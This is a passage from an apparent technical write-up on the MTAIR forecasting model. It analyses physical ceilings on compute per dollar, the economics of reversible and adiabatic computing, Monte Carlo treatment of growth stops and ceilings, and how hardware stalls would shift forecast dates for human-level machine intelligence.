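The bottom row is closest to the ceiling that MTAIR describes. It is useful for asking what physics permits, such as whether a given amount of compute could ever be affordable without reversible computing. It is much too high as a forecast of where growth will end, because it assumes perfect efficiency in everything except the loss of information.

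A simulation can combine the rows by first drawing the technology that comes after Moore's law and then drawing K from the matching distribution. It should also draw a future hardware cost, because the values in the last column assume that hardware is free. If a run stays with CMOS and hardware becomes only 100 times cheaper per FLOP, compute per dollar rises about 105-fold, even if energy efficiency reaches the central estimate of its limit, 200 times that of the H100 (own arithmetic).

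## Whether reversible computing removes the ceiling

MTAIR treats reversible computing as an on-off switch. In each Monte Carlo run, either it gets past Landauer's limit and the ceiling disappears, or it fails and the ceiling applies. Choosing a probability for the switch requires defining success. A reversible computer could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit allows a conventional chip, but it would have to run slowly, and slow hardware costs more per computation.

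### Gates that keep their inputs

To avoid erasure, a computer has to replace gates such as AND, which lose information about their inputs. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if each output can come from only one input. A reversible gate therefore needs as many outputs as inputs, as ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* notes.

The Toffoli gate has three input bits and three output bits. It leaves bits A and B unchanged and flips bit C if A and B are both 1.

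| A, B | AND output | Toffoli outputs if C = 0 | Toffoli outputs if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

If input C of a Toffoli gate is 0, the third output is A AND B. The gate's eight possible input combinations all give different outputs, so the outputs identify the inputs, and applying the gate a second time restores them.

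Toffoli gates can carry out any computation, but each AND uses up a fresh bit set to 0. The used bits accumulate, and erasing them to free memory would release the heat that reversible computing is meant to avoid.

### Bennett's construction

Landauer thought this problem made reversible computing a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). In 1973 Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a way to clear the used bits without erasing them:

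1. The machine runs the computation forward and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory, which is a reversible step.
3. It runs the computation backward, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value.

The procedure leaves only the input and the answer in memory and frees the rest for reuse. It takes about twice as long as the original computation. It needs enough memory to hold the whole history, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps, as *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* explains.

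Bennett reduced the memory requirement in 1989 by dividing the computation into segments and saving a checkpoint after some of them. The machine uncomputes earlier checkpoints to free memory and recomputes them when it needs them. For a computation of 1,024 segments, one version of the method uses 63 checkpoints and makes 3,969 segment runs, while another uses 11 checkpoints but makes 59,049 runs (own arithmetic from the paper's formulas).

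This extra work uses energy, because even a reversible step loses some at any finite speed. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, worked out when a machine with limited memory should erase a checkpoint instead of uncomputing it. The answer depends on the ratio of the energy used by an erasure to the energy used by a reversible step. If the erasure uses less, the machine should erase every old checkpoint. As the ratio rises, the machine should run longer reversible blocks and erase one checkpoint after each.

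If a reversible step uses one unit of energy, an erasure uses eight, and memory has room for four checkpoints, the best schedule advances the computation four stages with nine reversible steps and one erasure. That is 4.25 units per stage, compared with 9 if the machine erases every checkpoint. With room for 20 checkpoints, a single erasure could cover about 262,000 stages, but each stage might then take as many as 1,500 reversible steps (own arithmetic). Energy use can therefore fall far below that of a machine that always erases, but it cannot reach zero with finite time and memory.

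### Switching slowly

Reversible gates also need a different kind of circuit. A conventional circuit represents a 1 by charging a small capacitance, C, to a voltage, V. Connecting the capacitance to the full voltage at once turns ½CV² of energy into heat in the circuit's resistance, and discharging it turns another ½CV² into heat.

An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so the voltage across the resistance stays small. If charging takes time t and the resistance is R, the current is CV/t. The heat is the current squared, times the resistance, times the duration:

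energy lost = (RC / t) × CV²

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC. If t is 20 times RC, the circuit loses a tenth as much energy as a conventional one, and doubling t halves the loss (own arithmetic).

The circuit recovers the energy by lowering the voltage gradually, so that the charge flows back to the supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting conventional circuits into adiabatic ones, explains that the charge has no path back unless the circuit uncomputes the stored value. Adiabatic circuits therefore need reversible logic.

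Reversible computing could therefore help long before chips approach Landauer's limit. A transistor's switching energy is still roughly 1,000 times the limit, and an adiabatic circuit can recover part of that energy. If the technology works, it could raise both the ceiling set by Landauer's limit and the much lower one for conventional CMOS chips.

The loss approaches zero only as the switching time approaches infinity. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2023) calls the idea that these circuits would use no energy a common misunderstanding, often cited to dismiss the whole field. Superconducting adiabatic circuits have the same trade-off between speed and energy, according to *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022), which proposes a faster design that might avoid it.

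### The cost of slower hardware

Halving a chip's switching speed halves both the energy lost per operation and the number of operations per second. The chip then draws a quarter of the power, so two of them match the original output for half the electricity. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire, described this trade to the website FirstPrinciples. The drawback is the price of the second chip.

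Frank and Ammer (2017), in *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes*, state the general rule. Cutting the energy per operation by a factor of F means running at least F times slower, so the same output takes F times as many devices. Let h be the hardware cost per FLOP at full speed and e the electricity cost. Then:

cost per FLOP = hF + e/F

The cost is lowest when F = √(e/h), where it equals 2√(he). Frank and Ammer call the ratio e/h the power premium, and they include cooling in e. They note that cutting energy use by a factor larger than the power premium never saves money. This is because when F equals e/h, the total is already h + e, the same as at full speed.

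Electricity adds only about 10% to the H100's hardware cost (a power premium of 0.1). Even if a reversible version cost no more to build, running it at half speed would raise the cost per FLOP by 86%. Slowing down lowers the cost per FLOP only when electricity costs more than hardware, and more efficient conventional chips postpone that point. If efficiency improved 200-fold, hardware would have to become 2,000 times cheaper per FLOP before the two costs were equal (own arithmetic).

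Conventional compute per dollar is at half of MTAIR's ceiling when electricity and hardware cost the same. Beyond that point a slower reversible machine is cheaper, and compute per dollar rises with the square root of hardware capacity per dollar. Growth can therefore continue past the ceiling, but about half as fast as hardware capacity per dollar grows. If a dollar buys 20% more hardware capacity each year, compute per dollar grows by 9.5% a year (own arithmetic).

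### How leakage limits the gain

Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, so a slower operation loses more energy to leakage. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) models the energy lost per cycle as the sum of switching losses and leakage. The lowest achievable loss depends on the ratio of the time a device takes to lose its signal through leakage to the time it takes to settle after switching. Making the maximum efficiency N times higher requires increasing this ratio N²-fold and running N times slower.

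If l is the cost of leakage per FLOP at full speed, the formula becomes:

cost per FLOP = hF + e/F + lF

The minimum is now 2√(e(h + l)), which stays above zero even if hardware is free. The table compares the cheapest reversible machine with a conventional one, assuming both cost the same at full speed. In the last column, leakage at full speed is one ten-thousandth of the switching loss (own arithmetic).

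| Power premium (e/h) | Best slowdown without leakage | Cost reduction without leakage | Cost reduction with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none |
| 100 | 10 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 50 times | 35 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 500 times | 50 times |

With this much leakage, the gain can never exceed 50-fold. Raising the maximum to 500-fold would require another 100-fold reduction in leakage.

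### Test circuits in 2025 and 2026

The energy savings measured so far are small. Vaire, a London start-up founded in 2021, built a test chip called Ice River with a 22-nanometre CMOS process. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a leading advocate of reversible computing who now works at Vaire, told the magazine that Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recycles energy.

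Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an EE Times report, states that at 500 MHz the chip achieved a recovery factor of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy used to drive the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. The capacitors therefore recovered 44% of their energy and the adder 29% (own arithmetic), while simulations had predicted 50%. The adder is the better guide because it performs logic.

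These are the company's own figures, and the baseline was a conventional driver for the same kind of circuit, not a leading commercial processor. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and would aim for competitive power, performance and area with its second chip. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026), in the German technology magazine t3n, said that further demonstrators had to follow.

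Simulations and calculations give larger savings. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated small adiabatic circuits in a modern manufacturing process and found that they used as little as about a fifth of the energy of static CMOS. The advantage was greatest at lower frequencies and higher voltages. Higher voltage makes static CMOS less efficient, which may explain part of the advantage. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) presents a circuit analysis in which about 29/30 of the energy carries over from one clock cycle to the next.

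eeNews Europe reports that Vaire's long-term goal is a processor approaching 4,000 times the energy efficiency of conventional ones. Getting there from the adder's 1.41 only by slowing the circuit would require cutting the clock from 500 MHz to about 176 kHz, even without leakage (own arithmetic). Matching the original output would then take about 2,800 times as many circuits. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from better devices and power supplies.

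### Objections and replies

Losses in the power supply limit how much energy reversible computing can save. Adiabatic circuits draw their energy from an oscillating circuit called a resonator, which also serves as the clock. If the resonator loses 1% of the energy that passes through it each cycle, the total saving cannot exceed 100-fold, however efficient the logic is (own arithmetic). Distributing the clock signal is also difficult. Conventional chips use amplifiers to do this, but amplifiers would dissipate the energy that the circuit is meant to recover. Ice River used purely passive wiring instead, which can distort the signal over long distances.

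Reversible designs also need extra wires, storage for leftover outputs and time to uncompute. Vaire acknowledges that its approach uses more silicon area and has a lower top speed. If each useful FLOP takes five times as many operations, hardware and energy costs both rise fivefold, which cancels the gain at a power premium of 100 (own arithmetic).

Some computations have reversible algorithms with no such overhead. For computations in general, Frank and Ammer conjecture that no method beats Bennett's 1989 construction on memory multiplied by time. They have not proved this, but they show that reversible machines need extra time or memory in two special settings, one where programs can consult a particular external function and one where the memory holding a read-only input does not count towards the total.

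Errors set another minimum, because a machine that corrects an error and reuses its memory has to erase the record of that error. If one operation in a million fails at random, correction must erase at least 0.00002 bits per operation on average (own arithmetic). This minimum is very low, but a practical scheme would need many more operations to detect the errors.

Norton's more fundamental objection is that suppressing thermal motion at each molecular-scale step creates entropy. If every switching event created about 50 times k ln 2 of entropy, reversible circuits could improve on today's transistors by only about 20-fold (own arithmetic). In the control experiment by Jun and colleagues, a cycle that erased nothing took almost no work, which is evidence against such entropy creation in the memory itself. But they measured only the work done on the particle, not the energy used by the camera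 and control equipment, so the experiment doesn't show whether a complete machine could avoid it.

Advocates reply that most of these obstacles are engineering problems. Frank and Ammer knew of no fundamental reason why better engineering could not keep reducing leakage and supply losses. In slides for Sandia National Laboratories, Frank calls the remaining challenges "difficult (not insurmountable!)". *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) argues that cheaper devices and three-dimensional chips could eventually let reversible CMOS outperform conventional chips within the same limits on size and power.

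Cooler chips also fit closer together, which shortens communication delays. Frank and Ammer argue that for some parallel computations this would improve performance even if electricity were free. AI is a promising application because many chips can share the work. But Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that packing chips more closely to make up for their slowness raises the cost. The replies give good reasons to expect larger energy savings, but reversible computing would make compute cheaper only if hardware costs fell a long way.

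### A second ceiling

The on-off switch represents reversible computing poorly because the technology's gains are gradual. Ice River already saves energy but does not raise the ceiling on compute per dollar. Even a very successful reversible computer would still face leakage, overhead and hardware costs, so removing the ceiling and letting growth continue at r overstates the benefit.

The switch also has no date for the arrival of practical reversible chips, so MTAIR cannot represent growth that stops at the ceiling and later resumes. For example, if compute per dollar reached the ceiling in 2060 and the chips arrived in 2090, growth would pause for thirty years.

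A better version would draw the year reversible computing becomes practical, with some probability that it never does. Until that year, the original ceiling K would apply. Afterwards, compute per dollar could rise to a second ceiling of G times K, growing at about half the previous rate once it passes half of K. The yearly chance of stopping would apply throughout.

The cost formula gives a rough value for G. If hardware is nearly free and each useful operation takes g reversible ones, then:

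G = √(e/l) / 2g

With leakage at one ten-thousandth of the switching loss and a fivefold overhead, G is 10. Without the overhead, it is 50 (own arithmetic). Nobody knows what leakage or overhead a mature reversible technology would have, so these figures are not forecasts, and G should have a wide distribution. MTAIR's switch is the special case in which G is infinite, growth doesn't slow down, and reversible computing is ready before compute per dollar reaches K.

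## The two limits combined in one calculation

In each Monte Carlo run, growth ends at the random stop or the ceiling, whichever comes first. For most plausible values of the yearly chance of stopping, p, the random stop comes first. The ceiling then has no effect on the median run, but it can still largely determine the average across runs.

### One run, step by step

The MTAIR team describes the two limits in words, so anyone who programs them has to settle some details. One workable procedure for a single run is:

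1. Draw the year in which Moore's law ends and the growth rate until then.
2. Draw the post-Moore growth rate, r, and the yearly chance of stopping, p. Keep both fixed for the whole run.
3. Draw the ceiling in FLOP per dollar.
4. Draw the reversible-computing switch. If it is on, remove the ceiling.
5. Raise compute per dollar each year at the rate for that period. After Moore's law ends, first check whether growth stops that year. If it does, hold the level constant from then on.
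6. If a year's growth would take the level past the ceiling, set it equal to the ceiling.
7. Record the level for every year up to the end of the forecast.

In pseudocode, with g as the growth rate under Moore's law:

```
for each run:
    draw end_year, g, r, p, ceiling, reversible
    if reversible: ceiling = infinity
    level = current compute per dollar
    growing = true
    for each year of the forecast:
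        if year > end_year and random() < p:
            growing = false
        if growing:
            rate = g if year <= end_year, otherwise r
            level = min(level * (1 + rate), ceiling)
        record level for this run and year
```

The third step uses an absolute ceiling because K, the ceiling as a multiple of the level when post-Moore growth begins, depends on how long Moore's law lasts. Suppose K is 100,000 if Moore's law ends in 2030. If Moore's law instead lasts until 2040, with compute per dollar growing 30% a year, post-Moore growth starts from a level 14 times higher and K is about 7,300. With 20% annual growth after Moore's law ends, compute per dollar then reaches the ceiling around 2089 instead of 2093 (own arithmetic). A program that draws K independently of the end year would move the physical limit whenever Moore's law lasted longer.

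### How often growth reaches the ceiling

The base case assumes r = 20%, K = 100,000 and no reversible computing. If nothing stops growth earlier, it reaches the ceiling after ln K / ln(1 + r) years, which is 63 years. The chance that growth lasts that long is (1 − p)^63, or K^(−a), where a is the power-law exponent from the section on the yearly chance. The table gives the results for four values of p (own arithmetic).

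| p | Chance of reaching the ceiling | Median final level | Mean final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 100,000 | 56,000 |
| 2% | 28% | 520 | 31,000 |
| 5% | 3.9% | 12 | 5,500 |
| 10% | 0.13% | 3.3 | 300 |

These figures treat growth as continuous. A program with yearly steps gives slightly different figures, which are useful for checking the code. At p = 5%, 3.8% of runs should reach the ceiling, with a median of 10.7 and a mean of about 5,300 (own arithmetic).

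The ceiling sets the median only if at least half of all runs reach it. If the ceiling is T years away, p must be at most 1 − 0.5^(1/T), which is about 1.1% in the base case. This threshold changes slowly with K because exponential growth raises compute per dollar tenfold in under 13 years. It is 0.8% for a K of 10 million and 1.6% for a K of 2,200, the earlier central figure for conventional chips with free hardware, measured from the H100. If hardware becomes only 100 times cheaper per FLOP, K is about 105 and the threshold rises to 2.7% (own arithmetic). That is close to the central estimate of p, so the ceiling matters for a forecaster who expects conventional chips to remain in use and hardware to stay fairly expensive.

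Uncertainty about p also makes the ceiling more important. If p is fixed at 3.2%, growth has a 13% chance of reaching the base-case ceiling. If p is instead drawn once per run from the Beta distribution suggested earlier, which has the same mean, the chance is 24% and the median final level is about 96 (own arithmetic).

All of this assumes that p excludes the chance of reaching the ceiling. An expert who gives a 3% yearly chance that growth ends may already be thinking of physical limits on energy use, and adding a ceiling to the model would count those limits twice. The question put to experts should cover only the chance that growth stops for other reasons, such as a failed technology or unaffordable factories.

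### The mean with a ceiling

The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of its survival probability. The final level is at least 1 in every run, so the curve has height 1 from 0 to 1. Between 1 and K, the probability of reaching a level m is m^(−a), and no run exceeds K. The capped mean is therefore:

mean = 1 + ∫₁ᴷ m^(−a) dm = 1 + (K^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a)

When a is exactly 1, the formula becomes 1 + ln K. With p at 5% and r at 20%, a is 0.281, K^(1−a) is about 3,920 and the mean is about 5,500 (own arithmetic).

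Insurers use the same formula because a policy with a limit pays the smaller of the loss and the limit. *Limited Expected Values*, a table of formulas for common distributions, gives an equivalent expression for the single-parameter Pareto distribution. Goulet and Pigeon define the limited expected value in their software documentation as the average of min(X, d), where X is the loss and d is the limit.

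The mean of 5,500 describes a typical run poorly, since only 9% of runs end above it. The 3.9% of runs that reach the ceiling each end at 100,000 and together contribute 72% of the mean. Raising K a hundredfold therefore raises the mean about 27-fold, although most runs do not change. The table compares several summaries of the same simulation, with p at 5% and r at 20% (own arithmetic).

| Summary of the final level | K = 100,000 | K = 10 million |
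|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 | 12 |
| 90th percentile | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 99th percentile | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 34 |
| Mean | 5,500 | 150,000 |
| Gain implied by the mean cost | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the final levels, is much less sensitive to the ceiling than the ordinary mean. It suits questions about orders of magnitude.

*A Note on the Upper-Truncated Pareto Distribution* (Clark, 2013) illustrates the effect of the exponent with insurance losses above $1 million. Raising the maximum possible loss from $10 million to about $1 billion increases the average loss almost fivefold when the exponent is 0.75, but by only 11% when it is 1.95. Clark's distribution excludes losses above the maximum instead of recording them at the maximum, but the pattern is the same. In the hardware model, the exponent a is often well below 0.75,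 so the mean is even more sensitive to the ceiling.

### Averaging costs instead of gains

The last row of the table comes from averaging the cost of compute instead of compute per dollar. If compute per dollar ends at M times its starting level, the final cost is 1/M of the starting cost. The average of 1/M is almost exactly a/(1 + a), which is 0.22 in the base case with p at 5%. From that figure alone, a reader would conclude that compute becomes 4.6 times cheaper (own arithmetic).

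The average cost depends mostly on runs that stop early. A run that ends after one year leaves the cost at 83% of its starting value, while a 100-fold gain leaves it at 1%. Raising that gain to a million-fold would lower the cost by less than one more percentage point. Differences among the most successful runs therefore barely affect the average cost, but they largely determine the average compute per dollar.

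The difference can easily cause an error in MTAIR, because its hardware module divides the budget by the cost of compute. With a fixed budget, averaging the cost across runs and then dividing gives a 4.6-fold rise in available compute, while dividing within each run and then averaging gives a 5,500-fold rise. A forecast of HLMI needs neither average. The program should compare available compute with the requirement within each run, and only then summarise the runs.

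### Removing the ceiling from a simulation

Without a ceiling, the mean is infinite whenever a is 1 or less. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) illustrates the problem with the St Petersburg lottery, which pays 2^n dollars if a coin first lands tails on toss n. The expected payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play.

A cap nearly resolves the lottery's paradox. If the bank can pay at most 2^30 dollars, about a billion, the expected payoff is only $31 (own arithmetic). The lottery's exponent is 1, so the capped mean grows with the logarithm of the cap. In the hardware example the exponent is 0.281, and each tenfold increase in the cap K multiplies the mean by about 5.2. The mean is then finite but still depends heavily on K, which is uncertain.

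The ceiling has a large effect on a simulation's average. In 1,000 runs with p at 5%, r at 20% and no ceiling, the longest run of growth typically lasts about 142 years. Compute per dollar rises about 170-billion-fold in that run, which alone adds 170 million to the average. With a ceiling of 100,000, the same run adds 100 (own arithmetic). Clark warns of the same problem in a model of earthquake deaths with an exponent of 0.9, where "simulation results could be chaotic" without a maximum.

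With a ceiling, the average converges as the number of runs increases. At 10,000 runs, its standard error is about 4% of the mean if K is 100,000 and 7% if K is 10 million (own arithmetic). The standard error measures only the error from using a limited number of runs, so knowing the mean to within 4% is of little use if K could be 100 times too low. Chen and Wang also caution that bounds imposed to avoid an infinite mean can give varying or misleading results. When an infinite mean cannot be ruled out, they recommend methods based on ranked values, such as medians and other percentiles.

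If the reversible-computing switch removes the ceiling in 10% of runs, the overall mean becomes infinite again, even though only 0.4% of all runs both have the switch on and last long enough to pass 100,000. Ending the simulation after a century makes the mean finite, at about 70,000 instead of 5,500, but that figure depends on the choice of a century. Replacing the switch with a second ceiling ten times as high, as suggested earlier, gives a mean of at most 7,800 (own arithmetic).

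### Three ways to apply a ceiling

The instruction to let nothing exceed K can mean different things in code. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, study quantities with a distant upper bound, such as war deaths, which cannot exceed the world's population. They distinguish three ways to impose the bound:

- Hard truncation removes the values above the bound and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A program does this if it discards runs that pass K and draws new ones.
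- An absorbing barrier moves every value above the bound to the bound itself.
- A smooth transformation compresses high values so that they approach the bound without reaching it.

The absorbing barrier matches MTAIR's description, since a run that reaches Landauer's limit stays there. Hard truncation would be a mistake, because it removes the runs with the most growth. In the base case with p at 5%, it would reduce the mean from 5,500 to 1,600 and the median from 11.7 to 10.3 (own arithmetic).

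Taleb and Cirillo designed the smooth version to estimate averages from data, but a modeller could also use it to make growth slow down near the ceiling. If M is the level a run would reach without a ceiling, the compressed level is:

K − (K − 1) × e^(−(M − 1)/K)

When M is far below K, this is almost equal to M. A run that would otherwise have ended exactly at K ends at 63% of K. The mean falls to about 5,000 (own arithmetic), so whether the approach to the ceiling is abrupt or gradual matters much less than getting the order of magnitude of K right.

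### When the parameters are correlated

The procedure above draws r and the ceiling independently, but both depend on the technology that follows flat silicon. Stacked chips built from ordinary transistors are subject to the CMOS limit and may improve slowly, while a different kind of device could bring both faster growth and a higher ceiling. These cases would make r and the ceiling positively correlated. The correlation could also be negative, since reversible computers might exceed Landauer's limit but improve more slowly.

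Suppose p is 5%, r is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, and K is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10 million. The table shows how the results depend on which values of r and K occur together (own arithmetic).

| How r and K go together | Median | Chance of reaching the ceiling | Chance of a million-fold rise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth with the high ceiling | 7.8 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 266,000 |
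| Independent | 7.8 | 8.2% | 1.7% | 134,000 |
| Fast growth with the low ceiling | 7.8 | 13% | 0.03% | 2,000 |

The median is the same in all three cases because it is far below either ceiling. When fast growth comes with the high ceiling, fewer runs reach their ceiling, but the mean is twice as high as in the independent case because the runs that last long have room to keep growing. A modeller can therefore ignore this correlation when reporting only the median, but not when reporting the chance of very large gains.

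The yearly chance of stopping may be linked to K as well as to r, so that a high ceiling makes an early stall less likely. Very high final levels would then be more common than if the chance of stopping and K were drawn independently.

Sampling the technology first, as suggested earlier for K, captures these links if r and p also come from distributions specific to that technology. In MTAIR's network, this would require one extra node with arrows to K, r and p, and would not create a loop.

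Combining expert opinions can also remove a correlation. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes a conventional approach in which experts give a distribution for each uncertainty and the modeller may average their answers separately for each one. Suppose one expert expects slow growth with a low ceiling and another expects fast growth with a high one. Combining their answers this way produces some runs with fast growth and a low ceiling, which neither expert considers likely. The modeller can avoid this by picking one expert at random for each run and using only that expert's answers.

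### Which parameter to study for which output

Experts have limited time, and the most useful question to ask them depends on which output is needed. The table varies one parameter at a time from a baseline of r = 20%, p = 5% and K = 100,000 (own arithmetic).

| Output | Base case | p = 2.5% | r = 30% | K = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median after ten years | 6.2 | 6.2 | 14 | 6.2 |
| Median final level | 12 | 150 | 35 | 12 |
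| Chance of at least 1,000 times | 14% | 38% | 26% | 14% |
| 99th percentile of the final level | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Mean final level | 5,500 | 23,000 | 13,000 | 29,000 |

For forecasts about a decade after Moore's law ends, the growth rate r deserves the most attention. If p is below 6.7%, more than half of runs are still growing after ten years, so the median is the same for any p in that range.

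The yearly chance of stopping, p, has the largest effect on the median final level and on the chance of a 1,000-fold rise. Halving p roughly doubles the expected duration of growth and squares the median final level. The evidence reviewed earlier supports values of p from 1% to 6%, which give medians of 100,000 and about 8 respectively (own arithmetic). Better estimates of the ceiling, K, would not affect either output unless K turned out to be very low.

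The ceiling matters most for the mean and the highest percentiles. It also matters for whether a particular computation could ever become affordable. If a computation needs compute per dollar to rise a million-fold and K is 100,000, no run without reversible computing can reach it, however low p is. A forecaster asking this should first establish which technologies the forecast allows and how cheap their hardware could become.

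When experts estimate p, the yearly chance of stopping, the lower end needs particular care. In the suggested Beta distribution, about 35% of runs have a p below 2%, but they make up 71% of the runs that reach the base-case ceiling (own arithmetic). An expert's view of how low p could plausibly be is therefore more informative about very large gains than their best guess.

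## How much the forecast dates for AI depend on the two limits

If growth in compute per dollar stopped today, a forecast date for HLMI could move later by less than a year or by two centuries. The delay depends mostly on how fast budgets would keep growing and algorithms would keep improving. The yearly chance of stopping and the ceiling may therefore have little effect on the date, even if a forecaster holds firm views about both.

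### From compute per dollar to a date

Effective compute is compute per dollar multiplied by a project's budget and by the gain from better algorithms. An algorithm that needs half the operations doubles it. The hardware requirement for HLMI is met in the first year that effective compute exceeds it. MTAIR instead lowers the requirement as algorithms improve, which gives the same date.

Suppose HLMI needs 1,000 times more effective compute than the largest project can buy today, compute per dollar grows by 20% a year, budgets grow by 3% a year and algorithms do not improve. Available compute then grows by 23.6% a year and reaches the requirement in 33 years. If compute per dollar instead stops growing after 10 years, available compute has risen only about eightfold by then, and budgets must then grow 120-fold to meet the requirement. At 3% a year this takes another 162 years, or 172 in total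 (own arithmetic).

If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute reaches the requirement in 5.3 years when hardware keeps improving and in 6.1 years when it stops improving immediately. An immediate stop therefore delays the forecast date by ten months, compared with 201 years if algorithms don't improve (own arithmetic).

### The share of growth that comes from hardware

A short formula covers both cases. Let T be the number of years to the forecast date without a stop, and let growth in compute per dollar end after s years, before that date. Let w be the share of growth in effective compute that comes from compute per dollar, measured in logarithms so that the shares add up to one. Then:

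delay = (T − s) × w / (1 − w)

If compute per dollar supplies half of all growth, each year of progress still needed when it stops growing takes two years, or ten years if it supplies 90%. The table applies the formula to the example, in which HLMI needs 1,000 times more effective compute (own arithmetic).

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Share from compute per dollar | Years without a stop | Years if growth stops in year 10 | Years if growth stops now |
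|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 33 | 172 | 234 |
| 20% | 46% | 17.5 | 24 | 33 |
| 50% | 30% | 11.2 | 11.7 | 15.9 |
| twofold | 20% | 7.6 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| threefold | 14% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The ceiling affects the date only if compute per dollar reaches it before effective compute reaches the requirement. With constant growth rates, this happens when the required multiple, raised to the power w, exceeds K. In the top row of the table, any ceiling above about 380 times the starting level makes no difference. A ceiling of 105 times, the earlier figure for conventional chips if hardware becomes 100 times cheaper, would move the date from 33 years to 76. With algorithms improving by 20% a year, even that ceiling has no effect (own arithmetic).

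High ceilings start to matter when HLMI needs much more compute. If it needs a trillion times more effective compute and algorithms improve by 20% a year, compute per dollar would have to rise about 360,000-fold over the 70 years to the forecast date. A ceiling that limited the rise to 100,000-fold would delay that date by about six years (own arithmetic).

All these dates are for hardware only, but MTAIR's routes to HLMI have other requirements. If the hardware takes 17.5 years and the software takes 30, a stop that delays the hardware by 12 years doesn't change the forecast.

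### Budgets cannot grow quickly for ever

Fast growth in spending, like fast algorithmic progress, makes a forecast less sensitive to a hardware stop, but it has a clearer limit. Suppose a project's budget starts at $1 billion and grows 2.5-fold a year until it reaches $200 billion, which is 1% of a $20 trillion economy. The budget reaches that level in less than six years and then grows by 3% a year.

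If HLMI needs a million times more effective compute, and both algorithms and compute per dollar improve by 20% a year, effective compute reaches that level in 22 years. If hardware stops improving in year 10, it takes 32 years (own arithmetic). Compute per dollar supplies 14% of the growth in effective compute during the spending boom but 46% afterwards, so recent growth rates are a poor guide to how much a later stop would matter.

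Budgets and hardware could also stall together, because chipmakers pay for research largely out of sales. Suppose a forecast puts HLMI 11 years away, with budgets growing by 30% a year, algorithms and compute per dollar each improving by 20% a year, and HLMI needing 1,000 times more effective compute. If only one stopped growing in year 5, the delay would be 2.5 years for hardware or 4.3 years for budgets. If both stopped then, the delay would be 14.7 years, more than twice the sum of the separate delays (own arithmetic). A simulation that draws the two events independently would underestimate the chance of both happening.

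### Whether algorithms would keep improving

The small delay in the threefold example depends on algorithms continuing to improve at the same pace after hardware stops improving. Their progress may slow if it is driven mainly by hardware progress, a possibility MTAIR allows for. For example, researchers may find better methods mainly because they can run more and larger experiments.

In that case, if hardware stops improving immediately, compute grows only with budgets, at 3% a year, and algorithms improve by about 17% a year instead of tripling. Meeting the requirement then takes 38 years instead of 6.1. If only half of algorithmic progress depends on compute, it takes 10.5 years (own arithmetic). For a forecaster who expects rapid algorithmic progress, how much that progress depends on compute matters more than the exact value of p.

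Daniel Eth, in *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021), lists three ways MTAIR estimates dates: the separate routes to HLMI, analogies with other developments, and extrapolation of progress in automation and in the subfields of AI. The last two also have a compute-based version, which the model uses when hardware is the main driver. For extrapolation, the team expects a slowdown in compute to bring a comparable slowdown in capabilities.

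The formula for analogies shows why the team warns of very long timelines if compute levels off. Each doubling of compute has a probability of 1/(C + n) of bringing HLMI, where C counts the doublings so far, so the probability that HLMI arrives within the next k doublings is:

k / (C + n − 1 + k)

Suppose C + n is now 34, compute per dollar grows by 20% a year and budgets grow by 3%. If this growth continues for fifty years, compute doubles about 15 times and the chance of HLMI is 32%. If compute per dollar stops growing in year 10, compute doubles fewer than five times and the chance is 13%. If it stops growing immediately, the chance is 6% (own arithmetic).

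A stop in the growth of compute per dollar does not change the forecast in the version based on time. In an example that the team calls dubious, the yearly chance of HLMI starts at about 0.9% in 2022 and falls slowly with each year without success. The total chance over fifty years is 31%, whatever happens to hardware (own arithmetic). Two forecasters who agree about the chance of HLMI if growth continues can therefore disagree by a factor of five about the chance after a stop.

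### Does the end of Moore's law matter to anyone's forecast?

The MTAIR team member who doubted that the simple treatment of Moore's law was decisive asked to hear from anyone who would expect HLMI by 2035 if Moore's law continued, but who expects it by 2050 because they think Moore's law will end before 2030.

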